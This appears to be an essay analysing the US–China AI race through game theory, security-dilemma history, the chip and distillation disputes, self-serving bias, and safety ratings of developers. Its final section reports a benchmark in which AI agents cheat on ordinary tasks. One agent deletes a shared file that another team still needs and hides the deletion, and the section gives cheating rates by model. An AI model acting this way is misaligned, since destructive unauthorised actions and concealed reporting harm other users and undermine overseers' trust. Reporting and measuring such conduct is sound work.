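In another, less encouraging example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, and it regards Chinese success and a Chinese loss of control as equally bad. It builds because its own 10 percent risk of failure is lower than the 20 percent risk from stopping. It would stop if it put its own chance of failure above 20 percent. The choice therefore depends on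 how American officials judge American safety work, and the belief that they are the responsible side would mislead them about that.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, calculates how high the risk of losing control must be for the race to be a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It sets the value of nobody building superintelligence at zero, so racing against a rival that has stopped is worthwhile only if the expected gain from winning exceeds the expected harm from losing control. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of losing control. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

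The post then lists public statements about the risk by the heads of Western AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put it at 10 percent or more. According to the post, the company heads' own views imply that cooperation with China should be possible in principle.

That conclusion holds only if the risk is the same whoever wins. A chief executive who puts the overall risk at 15 percent may think it is 5 percent if their own company wins and 25 percent if a rival does. If the rival has stopped, the executive weighs only the 5 percent when deciding whether to race, and so is in a prisoner's dilemma even though 15 percent is above the crossover. Public estimates of the danger from AI in general do not show how much of it the speaker expects from their own laboratory.

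The same problem arises in a model from RAND, an American research institute. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

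(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.2, this gain is 1.8. If the cost is above 1.8, mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does a mutual race, as in a trust dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the same benefits and risks, and list this as a limitation. Suppose instead that each country puts the cost of its own acceleration at 1 and its rival's at 3. If both agreed on the average, 2, restraint would be stable. But when its rival keeps to the baseline, a country weighs the gain of 1.8 only against its own cost of 1, so it accelerates.

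So the two camps may disagree more about how much danger a developer should expect from its own work than about the structure of the race. Two rivals could even be in different games. If one thinks its project is dangerous and the other thinks its project is safe, the first would keep an agreement that it trusted its rival to keep, but the second would break it.

### Does repetition help?

Countries make these decisions repeatedly. In many games, repetition makes cooperation easier because players can punish cheating later. AGI weakens the threat of punishment because there may be no later round once it arrives. Abraham and colleagues add a probability that AGI arrives in each round, and payoffs from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. In their simplest version, each country commits to one strategy until AGI arrives.

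With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the temptation to accelerate is worth 0.8 if AGI arrives. For restraint to be stable, careful development must yield about 0.09 more per round than accelerating alone when the chance of arrival is 10 percent per round, and 0.8 more when the chance is 50 percent. Restraint that is easy to maintain while AGI seems distant could therefore collapse as AGI approaches, even if neither country changes its mind about the danger.

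In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where each does best by sabotaging the other. Root finds that repeated play adds to the pressure to compete, and that cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes catastrophic risks that accumulate over time.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) accepts that an unregulated race may become a prisoner's dilemma and proposes to change the payoffs. Developers would join a consortium, register their training plans in advance, share their models and undergo random audits, and the consortium would cut off any member that cheated. Members would lose more by leaving as the shared pool of knowledge grew. Young only sketches the argument that cooperation could be stable. It relies on a theorem for games in which everyone can see what everyone else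 does, but the audits in the model catch only 80 percent of the cheats they examine.

### Roussel and colleagues' four worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a pause on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly but with complete safety.

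Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, when a state loses nothing if its rival wins safely, to 1, when the winner takes everything. The cost of disaster, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, so *C* = 5 means a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the more the result depends on luck rather than on who is ahead.

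Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent from surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. These answers support assuming a substantial risk, but their choice of 15 percent is a judgement call, and they apply it equally to both states in their model.

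The model has four "worlds", which differ in which outcomes are stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. The world called Trust is a trust dilemma. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race, and no promise would change that. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance to catch up.

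For two equally capable states, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give these thresholds:

| | A joint pause is stable from | Pausing is best even if the rival races from |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |

In the first row, the states are in Preemption if they think a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, in Trust if they think it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, and in Safe Harmony if they think it is worse than that. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because cutting corners then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Against an equal rival that has paused, racing raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2.

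A capability gap between the states can make Subversion possible. With the leader ahead by 0.2, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does once *C* passes about 1.4, while the follower keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader is careful, even though both states fear disaster equally and have the same view of the risks. The leader could easily mistake this difference in behavior for a difference in character.

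The winner's advantage and the cost of disaster affect these thresholds only through the ratio *W*/(1 + *C*). This ratio expresses, on a different scale, what Armstrong and colleagues' model calls enmity, which is how much worse a rival's safe win is than one's own, as a share of the gap between one's own win and a disaster. The more a state dreads disaster, the lower its enmity, because losing to a careful rival seems milder by comparison.

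Roussel and colleagues think dread of AI is growing. They cite more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, a poll in which 61 percent of American respondents said AI threatened humanity's future, and a declaration on AI risks signed by 28 countries. They infer that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. However, the poll did not measure Chinese opinion. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and later called for a ban on superintelligence.

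### When fear is directed at the rival

In this model, growing fear leads to a pause partly because each state expects its own AI to be as dangerous as its rival's. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future work should let states hold different beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. Their formulas also allow for different beliefs about who is likely to cause one, and these differences have a large effect.

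If each state in the first row of the table thought its own racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15 percent, and racing still gave the same speed, a joint pause would be stable only if *C* were at least 6.8, compared with 1.6 before. The agreement becomes harder to keep solely because each state is more confident in itself, since a rival that has paused poses no danger to distrust.

Now suppose each state accepts that its own racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster but thinks its rival's carries 30 percent. If both race, each wins half the time, so a state puts the total risk at 22.5 percent. If it pauses while its rival continues, its own chance of winning falls to 18 percent and the rival wins the other 82 percent of the time. The state then puts the total risk at 24.5 percent, so it believes that pausing makes a disaster more likely.

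This state would not pause alone, however high *C* was. If its rival is racing, the more it fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to race too. Fear of disaster becomes a reason to race once a state thinks its rival is about 1.6 times as dangerous as itself. If the two risks were equal at 15 percent, pausing alone would lower the total risk from 15 percent to about 12.

Fear can still keep both states from breaking a joint pause, since a state that resumes introduces a danger that was not there before. But a state that thinks its rival's project is more dangerous than its own needs more trust to pause in the first place. At *C* = 5, a state that thinks both projects are equally dangerous should pause if it is at least 20 percent sure that its rival will. If it thinks its rival's project is twice as dangerous as its own, it needs to be at least 45 percent sure. Rising alarm about AI could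 therefore move states from Preemption to Trust without ever taking them to Safe Harmony.

This weakens Roussel and colleagues' inference from opinion polls. Someone who says that AI threatens humanity may be thinking of their own country's AI, a rival's, or both. The model needs data that distinguish these cases, because fear of one's own AI favours restraint and fear of a rival's can favour the opposite.

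### Rivals who disagree about how hard safety is

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, do model disagreement, but of a different kind. In their model, competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. They disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, and a competitor who thinks safety requires little of it sees less need to devote computing power to safety.

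In one set of simulations by Jensen and colleagues, two competitors were equally good at making AI safe, but one judged this ability correctly and the other overestimated it. The researchers halved the price of computing for one competitor at a time to see which subsidy left the world safer. Subsidizing the accurate competitor was better when the other was wildly overconfident, but it often reduced safety when their estimates were closer. The finding about wild overconfidence also fails if any competitor, not just the winner, can cause a disaster.

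A variant in which the competitors disagree about how costly a disaster would be suggests why helping the more careful one can backfire. When the careful competitor is subsidised, the less careful one cuts its own safety spending to keep up, and the careful one may be unable to offset the cut. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove that they hold in general.

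A disagreement about how hard safety is can easily turn into distrust, even when both sides are sincere. A developer who thinks safety is expensive will see a rival spending little on it and conclude that the rival is reckless. The rival, who thinks safety is cheap, believes that same spending is enough and may suspect the first developer of exaggerating the danger to slow others down.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, each competitor knows exactly what the other believes. Real governments have to guess what their rivals believe, including what their rivals guess about them. In the pause-or-race example, a government might be sure that its rival's offer to pause was sincere but still expect the rival to race, because it believed the rival was less than 86 percent sure of the government's own sincerity.

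Beliefs also stay fixed in these models, while real beliefs change in response to events. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves, and a government that sees a rival cutting corners may likewise trust it less afterwards. This could deepen the distrust between the two nearly friendly teams described earlier. An unfounded doubt led each team to lower its safety level from 1 to 0.74, so if each then looks at what the other did, it will find real evidence of carelessness.

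## How defensive steps look threatening to the other side

Two governments that want only to be safe can still fear and distrust each other enough to start a race, even if neither has done anything wrong. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma and have studied it since the early Cold War.

### Fear without hostility

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he considered groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn, and the cycle can start even if no group wants conquest.

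In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), the historian Herbert Butterfield argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins, while historians looking back often find two parties who were each half right. This is partly because a government knows its own peaceful intentions and struggles to believe that anyone could sincerely doubt them. In *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, Booth and Wheeler (2008) trace to Butterfield the idea that leaders cannot enter into the fear that others have of them.

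*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this blindness can lead a state to treat a rival's fear as evidence of guilt. A state that thinks everyone knows it is peaceful will conclude that only an aggressor could object to its weapons. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. By this reasoning, if the treaty alarmed the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union must be an aggressor.

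Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own navy threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

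Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903, a British army memo considered a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and it recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. An official who asks only whether it is better for the United States or China to reach superintelligence first also leaves out the possibility that neither builds it.

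### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two explanations of how such conflicts get worse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them for students.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival and expects it to behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The state decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more, so two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. The model implies that the state should conciliate its rival instead.

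In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession and expects better behaviour, but the rival concludes that threats work and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, pushes too far and starts a war that neither expected. Under this model, a state should be firm from the start.

A state makes things worse if it conciliates an aggressor or threatens a rival that wants only security. Many British leaders thought that more skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and Jervis argues that this predisposed them to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security. Booth and Wheeler write that leaders face a dilemma of interpretation, over whether a rival's steps are defensive, and a dilemma of response, over whether to deter or reassure the rival. Leaders often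 have to choose a response before they have good evidence about whether the rival's steps are defensive.

The MIT notes suggest that firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. But some aggressors sincerely believe that their claims are fair, and conciliation may be safer with them. This matters when each rival believes it is the responsible one, because a government that thinks it is the careful one will see punishment as an unprovoked attack, even if it is wrong about itself.

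Another reason for firmness on AI is that concessions are riskier when they strengthen the rival, which can then take things that were previously out of its reach. Selling advanced chips is a concession of this kind, since the buyer can use them to train one model after another. An American official could therefore oppose the sales without believing that China's present leaders are aggressive.

### Suspicion without bias

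In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera describes security-dilemma spirals in which a state knows that its defensive measures will also threaten others. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, shows that a state can become more afraid when its rival arms even if neither makes a mistake in reasoning. Many other accounts of spirals blame psychological bias.

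Each state in Kydd's model is either greedy or interested only in security. It does not know which kind its rival is, or what its rival believes about it. States can build weapons and attack, and attacking first brings an advantage, so even two security seekers may fight. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, security seekers who trust their rival do not build, but fearful ones do. A state that sees its rival build therefore learns that the rival is either greedy or fearful, and has reason to be more suspicious.

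A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much more. Suppose a state initially sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy state always builds. The rival then builds. By Bayes' rule, the new probability depends on how many security seekers would have done the same:

| Share of security seekers who would build | Chance that a state which builds is greedy |
|---|---|
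| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 100% |

Acheson and Connally assumed, as in the last row of the table, that no innocent country could fear NATO, so any country that armed against it had to be guilty. An observer who understood how frightening NATO looked from Moscow would have been nearer the top, where an arms build-up is weak evidence of guilt. Suspicion therefore grows less when the observer understands the rival's fear, but in the middle rows it still grows even if the observer estimates that fear correctly.

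In some outcomes of Kydd's model, security seekers also hold back to show that they are harmless. Weak states and those that would lose a lot in an arms race or war are especially likely to do so. The gesture has to be risky enough that a greedy state would not copy it, but not so risky that a peaceful state would avoid it.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes doubt about a rival's motives from two other information problems, imperfect observation of its actions and uncertainty about its beliefs. In AI, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company has trained a dangerous model, let alone why.

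### Offence, defence and telling them apart

The security dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. Jervis attributes much of the variation to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The balance between attack and defence affects how long an arms race lasts. Suppose country A buys 10 units of arms, and each side can restore its safety by buying half as much as its rival last bought. B buys 5, A buys 2.5, B buys 1.25, and so on, and their total purchases approach 20. If each side had to buy nine-tenths as much as its rival last bought, the total would approach 100. If each had to buy just as much, the race would never end.

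The balance between offence and defence also determines whether striking first is an advantage. Before 1914, European leaders believed that a fast offensive would win, so they reacted quickly to one another's arms and, once war seemed likely, felt pressure to move before the enemy did. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. In Jervis's view, the technology of the time could have made Europe very stable if its leaders had understood it. Leaders can also overestimate the defence. In 1939, the French and British expected a defensive stalemate in the west, but Germany overran France the following year.

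The second variable matters because a state that can buy purely defensive weapons can protect itself without alarming anyone. Peaceful states can then recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to buy offensive weapons. Fixed fortifications are the clearest example, since they cannot advance into a neighbour's territory. In Jervis's analysis, nuclear missiles on submarines nearly qualified too, because they could retaliate against cities but were poorly suited to finding and sinking the other side's missile submarines. One side could therefore build more of them without threatening the other's ability to retaliate.

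Together, Jervis's variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states have to behave like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but rivals can be safe at the same time |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and states must watch for it | Doubly stable |

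Offensive and defensive uses of AI often seem hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. Even a system that only blocked attacks could cause alarm, as missile defence has. Booth and Wheeler describe how the George W. Bush administration presented its planned missile shield as protection from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that a country with a shield could strike first and then intercept any missiles fired in retaliation. An AI system that made one country invulnerable to cyberattack would raise a similar fear.

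Research on keeping AI under control is a better candidate for a purely defensive measure, because an accident could harm everyone. But like forts, it could still look threatening. In 1936, the German foreign minister predicted that countries in central Europe would change their foreign policies once fortifications in the west had made Germany safe from France. Reliable control might likewise make a government more willing to use AI against others. Whether a rival welcomed the research might therefore depend on whether it feared accidents more than domination.

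It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence, partly because that depends on what counts as an attack. If the worry is that a rival will build a better model, catching up seems cheaper than leading. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite having far less computing power. This resembles the short race in the example, where each response costs less than the purchase that provoked it.

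But being close behind would not reassure a country if a small lead could become permanent. Jervis recounts a similar argument among American officials about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed state could survive coming second in AI, each country can wait to see what the other does, which puts them in the upper right of the table. But if their leaders believe the loser will be defenceless, they will behave as though they were in the upper left.

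### Chips and distillation

The dispute over advanced chips shows how a step that one side sees as defensive can look offensive to the other. The dispute has no clear starting point. China created a state investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan, and added a second of about 204 billion in 2019. In 2015 its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, called for far more domestic production of key components. Chinese officials presented these measures as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers.

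On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. It said China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces, including its weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. China's plan for self-reliance had also become part of the American case for cutting off supplies. Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, cited China's investment in supercomputing and its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

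China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in December China brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had made this easy to believe when he said, three weeks before the controls, that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He later described the restrictions as narrow and denied that they were a technology blockade, but a Chinese planner could reasonably ask why a policy aimed only at weapons needed the largest possible lead.

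In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had expected. To its makers, the chip was a way to survive without American suppliers. Some members of Congress saw it as evidence that American export controls had gaps, and called for an end to all technology sales to Huawei and its chipmaker, SMIC. That October the Commerce Department tightened the controls, which now covered the A800 and H800, chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the earlier limits.

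China set up a third chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. On December 2 that year, the United States added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to a trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. Both governments said they were protecting national security.

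Even loosening an export restriction could look hostile to a government that already feared dependence on the United States. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Later that month, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

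The argument then spread from chips to models. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

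According to Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation to their American counterparts in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason China was closing the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

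That factual disagreement affects what each side should do next. If distillation explains most of China's progress, blocking it could protect the American lead. If it explains only a little, further restrictions would add little safety and give Chinese officials more reason to think Washington wants to hold their country back. The American chip controls, themselves a defensive measure, may also have encouraged the distillation that the next measure was meant to stop, since learning from another model's answers can take less computing power than developing the same skills independently.

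### When the aims really do clash

Some conflicts would continue even if both sides understood each other perfectly. QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) contrasts Butterfield with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who thought discord was part of the nature of things. In Morgenthau's view, knowing a rival's intentions would make little difference, because people follow their interests and emotions even when these conflict with what they know. Booth and Wheeler likewise say that once a state has concluded that another is definitely a threat, it faces what they call a strategic challenge rather than a security dilemma.

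The United States and China have incompatible aims over Taiwan, and they cannot both lead the world in AI. Better communication would not remove either conflict. But a government may want to lead because it values dominance or because it fears what a dominant rival would do, and reassurance could reduce its desire to race only in the second case.

The timing of the chip dispute offers mixed evidence. China's programme began eight years before the 2022 controls, so the controls cannot have caused it. The much larger fund of 2024 fits the idea that the controls made China more fearful. It also fits a long-term plan that was growing anyway, since the second fund, in 2019, was already larger than the first. But the second fund followed American restrictions on Huawei earlier that year, so it may also have been partly a response to American action.

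What a state buys can be evidence of its intentions, particularly if it had a less threatening way to protect itself. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that German rearmament was defensive. Chamberlain asked why Germany needed more weapons when no combination of powers could successfully attack it. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong because states underestimate how threatening they are to others. Inferring intentions from data centers is even harder because they have so many uses. Secret military use of a data center would be stronger evidence than its size.

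A concession can test the two models directly, since a frightened rival should relax and an ambitious one should ask for more. The test works only if the concession really makes the rival safer. The H20 sales were a poor test because Lutnick had described them as a way to keep China dependent, which would have made either kind of government wary.

The best way to test a rival's intentions would be to offer a deal that makes both sides secure but lets neither dominate. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each gave up some ability to attack the other. If the United States and China could check compliance with a similar deal on AI, a government that wanted only to be safe should accept it, while one that wanted to dominate would have reason to refuse. But acceptance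 would be evidence only of what that government wanted at the time. Japan, under different leaders, gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty.

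## Why the belief in one's own responsibility survives

Leaders, like other people, trust their own intentions more than a rival's. People think less of strangers than of themselves even when they have no quarrel with them, and psychologists have tried to measure how much of this tendency is irrational.

### How people judge themselves and their opponents

In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) analysed the answers of 270 people who rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits, ten each for morality (such as honesty), ability and sociability. Participants also rated how desirable each trait was. On average, they gave themselves 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3.

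A gap like this can be reasonable. People know less about strangers than about themselves, so a cautious guess about a stranger falls nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how large a gap caution could justify. On moral traits, participants described themselves in very similar ways, so anyone who felt honest had good reason to expect that most other people felt honest too. The researchers took each participant's view of the average person, calculated the self-rating consistent with it, and counted any excess above that rating as irrational.

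For moral traits, this irrational part made up more than nine-tenths of the gap. Ninety percent of participants irrationally inflated their ratings of their own morality, 81 percent their ability and 50 percent their sociability. The method tests whether people's judgements are consistent with one another, so it can't establish who is really more honest.

Tappin and McKay add that underrating strangers may be sensible if trusting a dishonest person does more harm than distrusting an honest one. A government could make the same argument about a rival's AI. That would justify guarding against the rival, but not the government's high opinion of itself, which caused most of the harm in the earlier pause-or-race example.

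*Motive Attribution Asymmetry for Love vs. Hate Drives Intractable Conflict* (Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges, 2014) reports five studies of groups that were already opponents, covering 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians. Participants attributed their own side's aggression mainly to love for its own members, and their opponents' aggression mainly to hatred of the other side. The bias shrank when the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate answers about the other party.

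Hughes and Stewart (2025) write in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that nobody had yet replicated that result. They put similar questions to 635 Democrats and Republicans. People who felt more threatened by the other party thought worse of its motives, but no better of their own party's. This is a correlation, so disliking the other party may make people feel threatened, as well as the reverse.

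Opponents sometimes do act out of hatred. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) let sports fans and party supporters keep some money, use it to help their own group, or use it at the other group's expense. Hostility to the other group played a larger part when the groups were bitter enemies or the conflict was about morality.

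The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner found the same pattern of matching accusations in the Cold War. He spoke Russian, and in 1960 he travelled around the Soviet Union and talked with ordinary people. *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961) describes how closely their picture of the United States matched the American picture of the Soviet Union. People in each country said that the other's government was the aggressor, exploited and deceived its people, lacked their real support, could not be trusted, and pursued policies that verged on madness.

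Bronfenbrenner also describes American schoolchildren looking at photographs of Soviet roads lined with young trees. The children guessed that the trees were there to hide what lay beyond the road or to make work for prisoners. They thought trees along American roads were there to give shade or keep down the dust.

These were one traveller's informal conversations, and Soviet citizens may have kept to the official line with a foreigner. Two sides can also make the same accusation against each other without being equally wrong. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baroch (1982) criticised Americans who assumed that the Soviet Union was much like their own country. Baroch called the 1960s idea that the two systems would converge a myth and the 1970s hopes for détente an illusion.

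### From people to companies and governments

The people who run companies and states have feelings about themselves, even though the organizations do not. Waytz and colleagues' findings are the more relevant here because they concern groups in conflict, but their participants were ordinary members of those groups, who had no intelligence briefings and no responsibility for a decision.

An institution can correct its members' biases by paying outsiders to look for faults in its work, or by rewarding analysts for being right about a rival, much as the researchers paid their participants. It can also make the biases worse. An analyst who reports that the rival is careful may weaken the case for their own budget, and a company that tells investors and recruits it is the safe choice has little to gain from finding out that it isn't.

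It is also unclear whether feeling superior makes people behave worse. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews experiments in which feeling morally superior made no difference to people's behaviour, and others in which people who felt superior then behaved better. A developer that prides itself on safety may work harder to deserve the reputation, but how it sees other developers is more of a danger in a race.

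### How unbiased rivals can each think themselves safer

A developer knows about all its own precautions but only some of its rival's. Suppose two developers each run the same ten safety checks on a new model and publish four of them. If each thinks there is an even chance that its rival ran each of the other six, it will expect the rival to have run seven in total. Each will then believe it ran three more checks than its rival, although both ran ten.

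Either developer could correct the error by reasoning that a similar company probably takes similar precautions. Tappin and McKay's participants failed to make this inference about honesty. Developers also see their own near misses and rarely hear about a rival's, which should make them more modest, as long as bad news reaches the people in charge.

Recruitment can have the same effect. Suppose two companies are equally safe, and many engineers have impressions of them that differ by chance. Half the engineers join whichever company seems safer to them, and the other half choose by salary. Everyone in the first half thinks their own company is safer, and so does about half of the second half, by luck. About 75 percent of the staff at each company therefore believe that it is the safer one, although nobody has changed their mind to suit their employer. The effect is weaker between countries,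 because most people don't choose which country they live in.

Rivals may also mean different things by "safer". A company that keeps its model's weights secret can cut off a customer who tries to make a pathogen. A company that releases the weights gives up that power, but it lets outsiders examine the model and prevents any one firm from controlling access. Someone who fears terrorism may prefer the closed model, while someone who fears concentrated power may prefer the open one. Rivals who agree about the engineering can still want different governments to have the resulting model.

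Because responsibility is an ambiguous trait, each rival can be right, by its own standard, that it is the responsible one. Tappin and McKay note that people flatter themselves most about traits that are both ambiguous and desirable, as responsibility is.

### How developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is one attempt to apply a common measure. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Scores range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table compares them with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

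| Company | Country | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

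In July, the American companies averaged 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. That supports an American belief that American companies are more careful, but only for some of them. Anthropic and xAI were about 2 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, while Meta received a D− and xAI an F.

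No company, including the leaders, scored higher than a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the danger of catastrophe from very advanced AI. So a company could be right that it is more careful than its rivals and still be far from careful enough.

The index partly measures openness, since ten of its indicators concern information sharing. A company therefore gets little credit for precautions it doesn't disclose. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. A Chinese official might reply that a binding rule protects people better than a voluntary promise. Six of the seven experts work in North America or Britain and one works in Beijing, so their shared view of good practice may partly reflect where they work.

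Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the American security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

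Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent. Four open-weight models cheated in between 16.6 and 44.1 percent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that open-weight models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot ranked near the bottom. Two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more often, in 50.9 and 62.8 percent of runs respectively.

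Differences within one company can be just as large. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. These estimates are rough, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent.
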